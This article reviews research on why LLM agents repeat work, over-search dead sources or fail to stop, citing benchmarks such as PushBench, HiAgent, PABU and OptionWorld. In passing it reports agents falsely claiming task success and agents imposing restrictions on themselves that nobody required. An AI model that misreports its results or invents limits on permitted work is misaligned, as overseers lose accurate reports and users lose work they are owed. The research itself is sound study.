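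Permission to answer from memory hardly changed the success of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B started answering earlier, but often too early. When the source would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

The budget condition added the limit of eight actions, a counter, and a warning that an unanswered question would count as wrong. When the source was dead, the three smaller models then gave 51–79% of their answers at the last possible action. Overall, two of them succeeded about as often as under the enforced rule, and Qwen2.5-7B succeeded more often, at 32.8% against 23.7%. When the researchers doubled the budget, the median answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The agents made roughly twice as many calls to a dead source without answering more questions correctly.

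The agent lost nothing by waiting for the deadline, because searching carried no penalty and an answer from memory was worth as much at the sixteenth action as at the sixth. Whoever was paying for the calls bore the expense of the extra searches.

The next condition therefore deducted 0.05 points for each search or lookup, with a correct answer earning 1 point. An agent that waited from the sixth action to the eighth lost 0.10 points. The smaller models still mostly answered at the deadline. Qwen3-32B was the only model that partly followed its judgments about when to stop. This is better evidence of a failure than the budget condition, because delay now lowered the agent's score.

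Writing the stopping rule into the prompt had mixed effects. The rule was to stop searching and answer after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed it, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of their judgments.

Losing count doesn't seem to explain this either. In another condition, the harness wrote the agent's latest judgment and its running count of useless results into the conversation. The agent then had to weigh continuing against answering, write down a decision and act on it. The three smaller models still didn't stop in response to the count. If they followed their written decisions, they failed to conclude from "five useless results" that they should answer, rather than failing to act on that conclusion.

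Finally, the researchers had the harness enforce the rule. After five consecutive judgments of "useless", it removed the search and lookup tools and asked for an answer. Δ is bound to be positive here because the harness makes the agent stop on the evidence, so the change in success is more informative. Overall success rose by 2.6 to 6.4 percentage points across the four models. A repeat on 300 new questions gave similar gains, and Δ without the rule was again negative for every model.

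The gain didn't depend on the agent judging especially well, since a simple program that called a result useless if it shared few words with the question did about as well. For Qwen2.5-7B, triggering the same rule at random produced 3.4 of the 4.5 points gained, so most of the benefit came from making the model answer at all. Timing mattered more for Qwen3-8B, which gained 2.6 points from the rule but only 0.5 when it was triggered at random.

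The rule also suited this test, in which no source recovered after more than three failures. When the researchers added sources that recovered after five failures, enforcing the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41.0% to 19.7%.

A further experiment suggests a narrower explanation of the gap. The researchers gave agents a backup search tool, which the prompt described as slower and more expensive. When the main tool failed throughout, Qwen3-8B switched to the backup by the fourth action on 73% of questions, Qwen3-32B on 95%, and Llama-3.1-8B on only 17%. The Qwen3 models could therefore stop using a source they judged useless when the right response was to search elsewhere. They may have had difficulty giving up on evidence and answering without it.

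### Claude, reasoning and training to search

Some larger models had the same problem. In runs where the harness enforced the rule, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless on 284 questions. The harness made it answer at that point, and it was right on 114 of them. Without enforcement, it answered by itself on only 1 of the same 284 questions. Its overall success was 50.1% without enforcement and 59.8% with it.

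For this model, however, stating a price per call in the prompt worked at least as well as enforcing the rule. On a subset of 200 questions, success was 51.8% without help, 56.1% with the rule in the prompt, 61.1% with the enforced rule and 66.3% with the stated price. With the price, the model gave an answer on nearly every question that had a dead source, but it was hardly more likely to stop after a longer series of failures. Both prompt conditions were run after the researchers had fixed a formatting problem that spoiled about 4–5% of the earlier runs, which could account for much of the price condition's lead over the enforced rule.

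Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help. The researchers hadn't saved most of its individual judgments, so they compared sources that failed from the start with sources that failed from the third result. At the same step, the model was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the source had failed from the start. It answered on 69 of 100 questions with a dead source. But on the 65 questions where the enforced rule took effect, the model without the rule had run out of actions on 29. The rule raised its success on dead sources from 40% to 51%, but its overall success only from 63.2% to 65.3%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

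Qwen3-32B stopped much more often with reasoning turned on. When the source was dead, it answered 97% of the questions, compared with 11% without reasoning. But when the source would have recovered after two failures, it answered 47% of the questions before getting any real result. Its Δ was +0.01, with a margin of error from −0.18 to +0.17, so a moderate effect of the evidence is still possible. With both reasoning and a stated budget, the model showed some signs of responding to the length of the failure. Claude Sonnet 5 ran without reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how a frontier model would behave if it reasoned before every action.

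Training on search tasks doesn't necessarily help. Search-R1 is a search agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and is rewarded for good results. When its source was dead, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until it ran out of actions on 45%. At any given step, it was no more likely to answer if the source had been failing for longer. The researchers couldn't interpret Search-R1's Δ because the agent also called 89% of real search results useless. These results cover only one agent and don't show the effects of different training rewards.

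### Finding nothing and finding enough

All these results concern a source that has stopped providing anything useful. The agent still lacks the answer, so its subgoal is unfinished and it has some reason to carry on. An agent that has already found the shop's address has no such reason to search for it again. Judging that a result is useless also differs from judging that a subgoal is finished, so an agent might fail to act on the first judgment and still act reliably on the second.

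Agents in Chen and colleagues' simulated house often failed in the second way, reaching the goal but not ending the episode. InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B had nearly equal completion rates, but InternVL3.5-38B reported correctly less often. It never submitted a report in 201 of the 399 episodes in which it reached the goal, compared with 166 of 392 for Qwen3-VL-32B. In these episodes, the agents mostly kept moving around the house or clicking on things.

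Some models rarely failed this way. GPT-5.4 failed to report in only four of the 292 episodes in which it reached the goal, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in four of 577. When agents reported correctly, they did so within about two steps of reaching the goal on average, so slow recognition wasn't the usual problem. The prompt's warnings against claiming success too readily didn't cause the failure either. InternVL3.5-38B ran out of steps without a report in 66.1% of all episodes with the warnings and 68.2% without them.

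Many of these agents may have lacked evidence that they had succeeded. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal without ending the episode correctly 225 times. In 79 of these episodes, the agent had to click on a visible object, and a correct click did not change the image. In another 49, it had to get close to an object without any measurement of its distance.

Tasks such as opening a fridge give better evidence, because success usually changes what the agent sees. On tasks that combined approaching an object with one such interaction, InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal 39 times and ended the task correctly nine times. Qwen3.6-27B, a stronger model, reached it 68 times and ended the task correctly 36 times. So agents carry on after satisfying a subgoal even when they can probably see that they have succeeded.

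*Bounded Loops* (2026) argues against relying on agents' own reports of completion, citing the 19.7-point difference in correct reports between the two models with nearly equal completion rates. It proposes giving the decision to a separate check that the agent can't alter, which would avoid the problem whether the fault lay in judgment or action. However, it attributes part of the difference to agents that claimed success without achieving it. Such claims can't explain a gap between models that reached the goal equally often, because a false claim of success turns one kind of failure into another without changing the number of successes.

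False claims of success are still a serious problem. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, falsely claimed success in 650 of the 1,000 episodes. It had made no measurable progress in 88% of those, so pressing it to stop sooner would hardly help.

Neither study shows whether agents carry on after correctly judging that a goal has been met. Zhang and colleagues recorded agents' judgments, but their test involved a failed source. Chen and colleagues did test satisfied goals, but without recording judgments along the way. To test this directly, researchers could copy the conversation after the agent has turned on the lamp, ask in the copy whether the lamp is on, and check whether agents that answer correctly keep going in the original.

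### The same gap in other decisions

Agents also have to decide whether to use a tool at all. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted a tool as necessary for a model if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. They then offered four small models a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions. The models either used an unnecessary tool or failed to use a necessary one on 26.5–54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of the factual questions.

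Some of these mismatches were unnecessary calls. On 1,526 of 4,000 arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B called the calculator even though it had solved the problem in all ten attempts without one. Because the model could already produce the answer, these calls are closer to repeating finished work than continuing to search a source that yields nothing is. Using a calculator to check an answer can be reasonable, though, and other models made the opposite error. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, didn't use the calculator on 1,559 problems where it needed one.

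To locate the error, Cheng and colleagues trained two probes on each model's activations. One predicted whether the tool was necessary, and the other predicted whether the model would call it. In most of the mismatches they traced, the first probe was right even though the model's action was wrong. Each probe defines a direction in activation space. If necessity determined the action, the two directions should be similar, with a cosine near 1. But they were almost perpendicular at the point where the model produces its next token. For the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, the cosines were −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on factual questions.

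Cheng and colleagues interpret this as the model recognising that it needs a tool but failing to act on it. But their method favours that conclusion, because they trained the first probe on correct answers about whether a tool was needed, while the model had no such training for its own decisions. The probe could therefore be right more often than the model, and on arithmetic it may only be detecting that an expression is long. When the researchers used the probe to make the decision on new problems, Qwen3-8B's mismatches fell from 41.58% to 9.42% on arithmetic and from 30.49% to 19.92% on factual questions. This shows that the activations contain useful information, but it doesn't establish that the model had formed a judgment and then ignored it.

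Asking the models directly whether they needed a tool gave nearly the reverse of the pattern with the broken search tool. Qwen3-8B's answers about whether it needed a calculator had a correlation of only 0.20 with its actual needs, but it then acted against its answer on just 2.12% of the problems. The wording may matter, because "do you need a tool?" is about the next action, whereas after "was that result useful?" the agent still has to work out what to do. The answer about the calculator also stayed in the conversation. Asking the question also changed whether Qwen3-8B called the calculator on almost half of the problems.

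A gap between reasoning and action can also make an agent stop exploring too soon. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 models on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among buttons with unknown average rewards. The agent has to try enough buttons to find a good one and then keep choosing it. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but even when it was correct, 64% of their actions were greedy, meaning they chose the button with the best results so far. With ten buttons, the two larger models tried only about 65% of them in 50 steps. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between reasoning and action. The models date from 2024, so these percentages may not apply to current models.

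GPT-5.5, a more recent model, sometimes recognises that a task is impossible and still doesn't stop properly. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave it tasks that it couldn't complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks but gave a fully correct response in only 26, which meant abandoning the task by the agreed procedure, giving the right reason and not inventing a result. The difference therefore includes procedural errors as well as cases where the agent kept working.

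The researchers then used an automated search to improve the harness without retraining the model. When the search rewarded the agent only for abandoning tasks correctly, fully correct responses rose from 45.3% to 93.8% on the tasks used to select the harness. A similar search on customer-service tasks did not improve results on new impossible tasks, where the agent still responded correctly in 8 of 32. On 32 new tasks that it could have completed, its success rate fell from 59.4% to 28.1%.

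## Losing track of a long history as an explanation

An agent may carry on working because it doesn't realise that a subgoal is finished. The argument for this explanation has three premises:

1. The agent has to work out which subgoals are satisfied from a transcript that grows with every step.
2. It does this less reliably as the transcript gets longer and fills up with irrelevant material.
3. When the agent fails to notice that a subgoal is satisfied, the subgoal looks unfinished, so the agent works on it again.

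If agents repeat subgoals because they lose track of a long history, an explicit record of finished work should reduce repetition. Several research groups have built agents that keep such a record, and these agents usually complete more tasks. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from better tracking of finished work.

The first premise holds for a plain agent loop but not for the Wikipedia game, where models looped even though every prompt listed the pages they had visited.

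The third premise leaves out the opposite mistake, in which an agent treats an unfinished step as finished. In Zambrano and colleagues' map task, the agent never clicked "Go", which was step 2 of its plan, but its prompt listed step 3, reading the walking time from the results, as just executed. Losing track can therefore lead an agent to skip steps as well as repeat them, and a mistaken record can itself cause the error.

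### Whether longer histories make agents less reliable

Agents often do worse late in a long run. *HiAgent* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4-turbo, an older model, in five simulated environments where tasks typically take more than 20 steps. In the block-stacking environment, fewer than 10% of the actions the agent chose after step 20 were possible.

That doesn't show that the length of the history caused the errors. A run ends when the agent succeeds, so the runs that continue past step 20 are mostly those where the agent is already struggling. Here the agent succeeded on only 30% of the tasks, which left many failing runs to lower the figures for later steps.

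Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. On the retail tasks in PlanBench-XL, accuracy generally fell as the shortest route to the answer got longer. An agent that gets each call right 95% of the time, however long its transcript, will get five calls in a row right 77% of the time and nine in a row 63% of the time. Accuracy should therefore fall on longer routes even if the agent's grasp of its history never gets worse.

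PushBench, a benchmark by Cai and colleagues, has a similar complication. In its main set of tasks, the agent searches three open-source Python projects for items that fit a description and submits their identifiers until it reaches a target of 10, 25, 50 or 100. Many agents that could reach 10 never reached 50 or 100. But the step limit rose only from 30 for 10 items to 180 for 100, so agents had 1.8 steps per item instead of 3. Agents can submit several items in one step, but the larger targets still left them less room for wasted steps.

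A better test of the second premise would change the history and leave the task alone.

### Replacing finished subgoals with summaries

HiAgent comes close to such a test. The agent names a subgoal before it acts. When it decides that it has achieved the subgoal, the harness replaces the detailed steps with a summary, which includes an assessment of whether the subgoal was in fact achieved. While working on subgoal n, the agent therefore reads

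m = (g₀, s₀, …, gₙ₋₁, sₙ₋₁, gₙ, aₙ₀, oₙ₁, …),

where each g is a subgoal, each s is the summary of a past subgoal, and the a's and o's are the actions and observations for the current one. The agent can call up the details of an earlier subgoal if it needs them.

| Environment | Success with full history | Success with HiAgent | Change in average steps | Change in context length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
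| Stacking blocks | 30% | 60% | −6.4 | −33% |
| Moving objects between rooms | 50% | 50% | −0.4 | −50% |
| Changing a tyre | 10% | 60% | −9.4 | −26% |
| Mixing cocktails | 10% | 30% | −2.4 | −33% |
| Text adventures | 5% | 10% | −0.5 | −33% |

With HiAgent, the average success rate doubled from 21% to 42%, and runs took 3.8 fewer steps on average. Successful runs end early, while failing ones can continue to the 30-step limit, so a higher success rate lowers the average number of steps even if agents repeat just as much finished work. When the task was to move objects between rooms, HiAgent left the success rate unchanged and saved only 0.4 steps. It also removed the most text on this task, so clutter wasn't holding the agent back there.

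On the tyre task, Hu and colleagues tested naming subgoals separately from hiding old details. An agent that named subgoals but kept its full history succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 10% for the ordinary agent and 60% for HiAgent. More than half of HiAgent's gain over the ordinary agent therefore came without removing anything from the transcript. Naming a subgoal may help the agent keep track, but it also makes the agent plan.

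Hiding old details helped only when something useful replaced them. In another version, the agent could see only the last observation from each past subgoal and couldn't retrieve the rest. It succeeded 30% of the time, less often than the agent that named subgoals and kept everything. These differences may amount to only one or two tasks, since the success rates on the tyre task all differ by multiples of ten points. Still, they suggest that shortening the transcript doesn't help if it removes information the agent needs.

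### Useful tools that agents had already found

Liu and colleagues looked for signs that agents had lost track of their history in failed runs on PlanBench-XL, where a single search can return up to 30 tools. An agent might make an unhelpful call because it hasn't found a useful tool, or because it has found one but doesn't use it.

The second problem was common. For 78.0% of the non-progress calls in failed runs, the agent had already found at least one tool that could have moved the task forward. Agents also favoured tools from recent searches, which accounted for 74.1% of non-progress calls. But in 44.7% of cases, a useful tool was available that the agent had found more than two retrieval windows (batches of search results) earlier.

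This pattern is consistent with agents forgetting tools that are far back in the transcript and picking from those nearby. But an agent that is working well will also mostly use recently found tools, because it searches for a tool and then calls it. Showing that failing agents rely too heavily on recent tools would require comparing the 74.1% with the corresponding share for calls that made progress, and Liu and colleagues analyzed only calls that didn't.

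They also found evidence that forgetting is not the whole explanation. After an agent had drifted off course, a useful tool reappeared in its recent search results in 42.5% of cases, but agents still often did not choose it. The figure was 53.4% in a harder version of the benchmark, where the harness replaced some necessary tools with broken or misleading ones.

The analysis shows that agents can overlook a useful tool even when it appears in recent text. It doesn't show how often this happens, because it covers only failed runs and so misses agents that spotted the tool the second time and succeeded. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents need to remember the tools they have found and also rank them by how far each would advance the task.

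These results also concern a slightly different kind of tracking. An agent that forgets a useful tool will wander, but it won't necessarily redo finished work. It would look up the order number again if it forgot that it had already found it.

### Training agents to keep a record

Another approach is to train the model to maintain its own record. In the method of Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PABU*, the model does three things at every step. It decides whether to save the latest observation, states which stage the task has reached, and chooses an action. Instead of its full history, it reads the latest observation and a compact record:

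b = [q, p, A_tried, A_available, O_saved]

Here q is the user's request, p is the current stage, A_tried lists the actions the agent has already tried at this stage, A_available lists the actions open to it, and O_saved holds the observations it chose to keep. The list of tried actions is necessary because an agent that knows only its current stage, such as looking for a mug, could keep opening the same cupboard.

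Across eight environments, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 81.0% of tasks in an average of 9.5 steps. The best earlier model trained on the same collection of runs completed 65.4%, and another completed 60.8% in an average of 13.0 steps. However, the new model did much worse than the 65.4% model in two environments.

Jiang and colleagues then trained a smaller, one-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, the simulated household, and added the parts of the method one by one.

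| Actions the model learned to produce | What it read | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions in successful runs | Full history | 48.5% | 14.5 |
| Only the actions that advanced the task | Full history | 80.5% | 11.9 |
| In every situation, the next action that would advance the task | Full history | 84.5% | 8.2 |
| The same | Compact record | 90.0% | 8.1 |

Changing the actions the model learned, while it still read its full history, produced 36 of the 41.5 points gained and nearly all of the saving in steps. The compact record added the other 5.5 points and halved the amount of text the model had to read. The record might have contributed more if the researchers had introduced it first.

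Even so, the third row is evidence against the lost-track explanation. A very small model reading its whole history took 8.2 steps on average, almost as few as with the compact record, so the full history can't have hindered efficient work much in this environment. The bigger problem was that the model had learned from runs that contained wasted steps. When the researchers kept only the actions that advanced the task, 12,963 of the 28,162 training examples remained.

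The task also determines which parts of the history are clutter. In further tests, Jiang and colleagues hid past actions or past observations from the model. In ALFWorld, the model needed its past actions but not its old observations. In a crafting game, old observations mattered more. In Wordle, where each guess depends on the feedback from earlier ones, it needed both. A fixed rule for trimming the history would suit some of these tasks and harm performance on others.

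Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, trained an agent that keeps a list of the places it has searched. One part of the agent sets subtasks and another carries them out. After each action, a third part rewrites a short progress note from the previous note, the action and the new observation. When the subtask is to find an object, the note ends with a running list such as "[Checked: cabinet 1, drawer 2]". In the training examples, the list includes a place only if the agent has searched it and confirmed that the object isn't there, and the search must end once the agent finds the object.

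The part that chooses actions receives only the subtask, the latest observation and this note. With Llama-3-8B, the agent completed 97.8% of held-out ALFWorld test tasks. The best comparison method, which also divides tasks into subtasks but keeps the interaction history, completed 75.4%. The note may not account for the whole difference, because the agents also learned from different training examples. Zhen and colleagues had a stronger model add subtasks and progress notes to expert runs.

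The agent did worse without the progress note, but that version didn't get the full history instead, so it had no memory of its actions within the current subtask. The comparison therefore shows that an agent needs some record of what it has done, but doesn't test whether a short record is better than a full one. Zhen and colleagues also don't report how often either version searched the same place twice.

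The Llama agent failed 3 of 134 ALFWorld tasks, all of the one type that asks for two objects of the same kind. In these tasks, the agent must repeat the same steps with a different object. Three failures are too few to support a conclusion, but finished and unfinished subgoals are easiest to confuse in this type of task.

### A harness that tracks and acts

PushBench allows a comparison between a record the agent can read and one the harness enforces. Cai and colleagues ran each model in four setups. The first was a plain harness that carried out whatever the agent chose. The second added a completion check that prevented the agent from stopping before it reached the target. The third had no such check but gave the agent a memory of its past actions, the identifiers it had submitted and the search pages it had seen. The fourth used a state-tracking controller that kept this information itself,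 removed duplicates from the agent's submissions, moved repeated searches on to the next unseen page, and blocked early stopping.

The table gives the success rate on 36 tasks for agents built with the LangGraph framework, with the share of duplicate submissions in brackets.

| Model | Plain | Completion check | Memory | State-tracking controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.3% (86.8%) | 2.8% (88.1%) | 5.6% (46.8%) | 72.2% (0%) |
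| GPT-4.1 | 30.6% (68.1%) | 38.9% (74.7%) | 47.2% (0.6%) | 72.2% (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.7% (66.3%) | 22.2% (74.3%) | 72.2% (0.5%) | 77.8% (0%) |

The controller's success rates ranged from 69% to 78%, with no duplicates in any condition, including those with a second, simpler agent loop. The completion check helped much less, and duplicates became slightly more common, presumably because agents that can't stop and don't know what they have submitted will resubmit more of it.

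The memory column is some of the best evidence that agents repeat themselves because they lose track of a long history. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 almost stopped submitting duplicates once they could read a record of past submissions, although duplicates were still allowed. If they had been keeping track of their submissions and repeating them anyway, the record wouldn't have made so much difference. However, the record may have supplied information that the plain agent lacked, in which case the plain agent had no history in its prompt to lose track of.

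A memory helps only if the model can use it, and GPT-4.1-mini, the weakest model, got little benefit from its memory. Nearly half of its submissions were still duplicates, and it stopped early in 58.3% of runs, which it had never done without the memory.

The controller's success rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the controller did part of the agent's work. Cai and colleagues tested its components separately with GPT-4.1. Removing duplicates did no better than the completion check. Remembering which search pages the agent had seen raised success to 44.4%, and combining the two didn't raise it further. Adding a buffer of documents found in searches, which the controller could submit, contributed the remaining 27.8 points. This may explain why GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 had the same success rate with the controller, even though their rates differed greatly without it.

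Eliminating duplicate submissions doesn't guarantee success, because the agent may still keep searching pages that contain no new items. In the simpler agent loop, only 11.2% of GPT-5.4's submissions were duplicates, compared with 55.7% of GPT-4.1's, but both models succeeded on 30.6% of tasks.

In a second set of tasks, the items were small jobs, such as checking or repairing a data file. Agents with the plain harness or the completion check finished none of these tasks. A controller that steered them back to unfinished items raised success to between 25% and 50%, depending on the model. Without help, GPT-5.4 completed no items and submitted no duplicates, so repeated submissions don't explain its failure. Cai and colleagues describe agents that kept inspecting items without submitting any. GPT-5.4 also did better with a general memory system (45.8%) than with the controller (25.0%).

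Asking an agent to keep its own records was less effective. Cai and colleagues tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, on the two largest targets, 50 and 100 items. Each agent reached the target in seven of nine 50-item tasks and three of nine 100-item tasks. Telling the agents to keep track of accepted and rejected items, searched pages and the number remaining didn't change these success rates. On the 100-item tasks, Claude Code submitted about 13 more duplicates per task with this instruction than without it, while Codex submitted about 9 fewer.

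### Fixed plans

A written plan might also help an agent keep track of its progress. Zambrano and colleagues compared agents that wrote a new plan at every step, like the one that kept cutting the price, with agents that followed a fixed plan written at the start by a separate model call. The fixed plan could be a list of subgoals, a checklist of requirements, pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) or a paragraph of prose.

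They used 158 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, that agents without a planning step had failed in all 25 attempts. The table gives success rates over five runs when the same model wrote and followed the plan.

| Model | New plan at every step | Subgoal list | Checklist | Pseudocode | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.1% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.8% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
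| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.7% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% | 5.6% |

No format was best for every model, and the standard errors of 0.4 to 0.8 points are large compared with most of the differences. Zambrano and colleagues also measured how consistently agents solved tasks they had solved at least once, and report that agents with fixed plans were more consistent. With Gemini, agents following a subgoal list succeeded in 53% of their runs on such tasks, compared with 39% for agents that kept replanning. But with GPT-4.1-mini, agents using the checklist or pseudocode were less consistent than those that kept replanning.

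The planner wrote the fixed plan once, as a checklist, and nothing ticked off its items, so an agent halfway through still had to work out from its history which requirements it had met. A fixed plan does prevent the agent from changing its plan at every step, which gives it fewer opportunities to put a finished step back on the list. The fixed-plan agents also had a separate model call for planning, so even a clear advantage would not have shown that they kept better track of their progress.

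### Failures with the facts in view

*OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of personal assistants, has the longest tasks among these studies. Agents managed the affairs of simulated people for 60 days, with 24 matters to notice and resolve in each of eight simulated worlds. In one such matter, an insurer reports that a premium is unpaid even though the bank has issued a receipt, and the agent has to sort this out before a deadline. Five of the six systems began a new conversation every day, carrying over saved notes, reminders of things to watch for and feedback on earlier actions. These agents depend heavily on their records, much like Anthropic's coding agents, which leave a task list and written notes for the next session.

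The systems resolved between 23.6% and 61.6% of the matters. Two language models proposed a main cause for each failure, and human reviewers checked each proposed cause against the full record. They classified 1,936 failures after excluding those caused only by the test's own limits.

| Main problem | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Information missing, not combined or not retained | 30.2% |
| Wrong action, or failure to adjust an action | 21.3% |
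| A restriction that the agent imposed on itself | 18.9% |
| Error in tracking or updating the state of a task | 6.4% |
| Error in carrying out an action | 2.0% |
| Not enough evidence to tell | 21.3% |

The 6.4% probably underestimates how often agents lost track. The first category includes facts that an agent read but did not retain, and the last may include more such cases. The share varied between systems, from 1.4% for Astra, which ran in Codex, to 13.9% for DeepSeek.

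Other evidence, however, suggests that much of the difficulty had another cause. In 49.5% of all failures, the agent had obtained all the main facts before the deadline. In the runs for which Zhang and colleagues had saved the models' inputs, the facts were still in the last input before the deadline in 35.5% of failures. A model can overlook a fact in its input, so this alone doesn't prove that the agent had identified the problem. But Grok identified a problem correctly and in time in 289 cases, and in 128 of them it never took a suitable action.

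These agents mostly failed by doing too little, so their trouble following up a request may not carry over to agents that repeat finished searches. The study still shows that a long task with many records to remember can go wrong mainly for reasons other than memory.

Saved notes sometimes made matters worse. One agent had a request rejected and recorded this as an instruction to wait for another document, which the rejection had not required. The agent was still waiting days later. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers gave agents a note that wrongly forbade them to contact someone. Correcting the note got the agents to make the permitted enquiries again. An agent with a record doesn't have to work out the state of the task afresh, but relying on the record also keeps it from discovering any mistakes there.

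### Why a record can help when memory is only part of the problem

A large gain from better records doesn't show that losing track caused most of the errors. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and any error makes it fail. At each step, the agent has a 5% chance of going wrong because it has lost track and a separate 5% chance of going wrong for another reason. It will complete the task 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). A perfect record would eliminate the first risk and raise this to 36% (0.95²⁰). The success rate would almost triple, although losing track accounted for only half of the risk at each step.

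A record can also help an agent that has forgotten nothing, by stating what the agent would otherwise have to deduce, as the summary in Park and colleagues' grid experiment did. PABU's list of available actions and HiAgent's named subgoals both record the past and guide the agent's next choice. PushBench's controller goes further and corrects the choice after the agent has made it.

Some failures remain even when the agent's context contains a correct record of what has happened. The reports from Wang and colleagues' agents were little better when the context included the true stage of the task, and small models kept using a broken search tool even when shown a running count of its useless results.

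When a summary such as HiAgent's replaces ten old searches with a sentence about what they found, it also removes ten examples of searching from the model's context. If models tend to repeat the actions they see in their context, this could reduce repetition even in an agent that already knew it had finished.

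## Copying earlier actions as an explanation

An agent may repeat a call simply because the call is already in its context. This explanation rests on two premises:

1. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their context.
2. An agent's context fills up with its own calls.

If both are true, each repeat makes the next one more likely, whatever information the agent has about its progress. But this argument is incomplete, because an agent that has made ten different searches has also set a pattern, and continuing it would mean trying an eleventh. Copying leads to repeated work only if the model copies the specific call rather than the habit of varying its calls.

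If a harness deletes old calls and their results, an agent that repeats itself because it has lost track of what it has done should repeat itself more often, while an agent that is copying its earlier actions should do so less often.

### How a model copies from its context

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running the model picks one. Components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. Some of these, known as induction heads, copy. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines them by a simple rule:

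[A][B] … [A] → [B]

If token B followed token A earlier in the context, the head raises the probability of B when A appears again.

Suppose an agent has run search("GameStop opening hours") and has just begun another search. The context ends with search(", as it did before the first query, so induction heads raise the probability of "GameStop". Once the model has written that, "opening" becomes more likely, and so on to the end of the query. This copying doesn't depend on whether the agent already has the opening hours, though other parts of the model may take that into account. It also begins only after the agent has chosen to search again.

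*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted induction heads by showing models a random sequence twice, so that only copying could predict the second half. Ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 induction heads. Agents need to copy, for example to carry a customer's ID from a search result into the next call. However, induction heads may not cause all repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that neurons linked to repetition lined up with induction heads in one small model, Gemma-2B, but not clearly in two others.

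### Repetition that reinforces itself

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repetition builds up in plain text by feeding a model the same sentence up to 100 times and recording the probability it gave to each token. After one earlier occurrence, the probability rose for more than 90% of tokens. It kept rising with further copies until it levelled off, and it rose faster for sentences with a higher initial probability. An agent's own calls usually have a high initial probability, since the model generated them.

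The model had 750 million parameters and used no tools, so the result is mainly of historical interest. Ordinary chat models have since become much less prone to such loops.

An invented example shows what this effect would do to an agent. Suppose the agent has made a call once and repeats it next with probability 0.2. After one repeat the probability of another is 0.5, after two it is 0.8, and from then on it stays at 0.9. If pₙ is the probability of the nth repeat, given that the earlier ones happened, the expected number of repeats is

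p₁ + p₁p₂ + p₁p₂p₃ + … = 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.08 + 0.08 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 1.10.

If the probability had stayed at 0.2, the expected number of repeats would be 0.25. In both cases the agent moves on at once 80% of the time. But when it repeats the call, it makes 5.5 repeats on average if the probability rises, compared with 1.25 if it stays at 0.2. With the rising probability, an agent that has already made three repeats will make nine more on average.

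Long loops are therefore consistent with copying but don't prove it. An agent that repeats a call with a fixed probability of 82%, perhaps because it sees no better option, will produce loops of the same average length. Telling the two explanations apart requires changing the context.

### Failed calls in small agents

The strongest evidence for copying comes from very small models. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with tools for contacts, files and calendars. Each test showed the model a faulty call and the resulting error message, then measured how likely the model was to write that call again. The change is

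G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C + a + o),

where a is the failed call, o is the error message, C is the context before the attempt and π is the model's probability. A useful error message should make G positive. It was negative for every model. Among four candidate calls, the failed one's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the system had recorded the call. The call's presence alone accounted for 83% of the effect. Compared with its probability after one failure, the same call was typically about 28 times as likely after two failures and about 56 times as likely after three. The second copy therefore raised the probability far more than the third, much as in the earlier experiments on plain text.

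Another version recorded that the call had failed but omitted its text. Replacing the call with a short description of the error removed 76% of the effect, and replacing it with only "attempt 1 failed" worked about as well. The text of the call therefore did encourage repetition in these models.

However, the test favours this result because the faulty calls were artificial errors that the models were unlikely to make, so their probability had a lot of room to rise. In live runs the agent makes its own errors, so the failed call is already likely. Gumaan ran one very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 24 tasks with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. With the failed calls in the context, 31% of the agent's failed actions repeated an earlier failure. Replacing the calls with descriptions lowered this share to 16%, although the margin of error just included no change. Deleting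 them raised it to 80%, because the agent was back in the context that had produced the error.

Larger models in the same family also copied less. Two of the six models never reproduced the failed call under greedy decoding. Since a failed call leaves its subgoal unfinished, these results do not show that agents repeat calls that have succeeded.

### Long histories and histories full of errors

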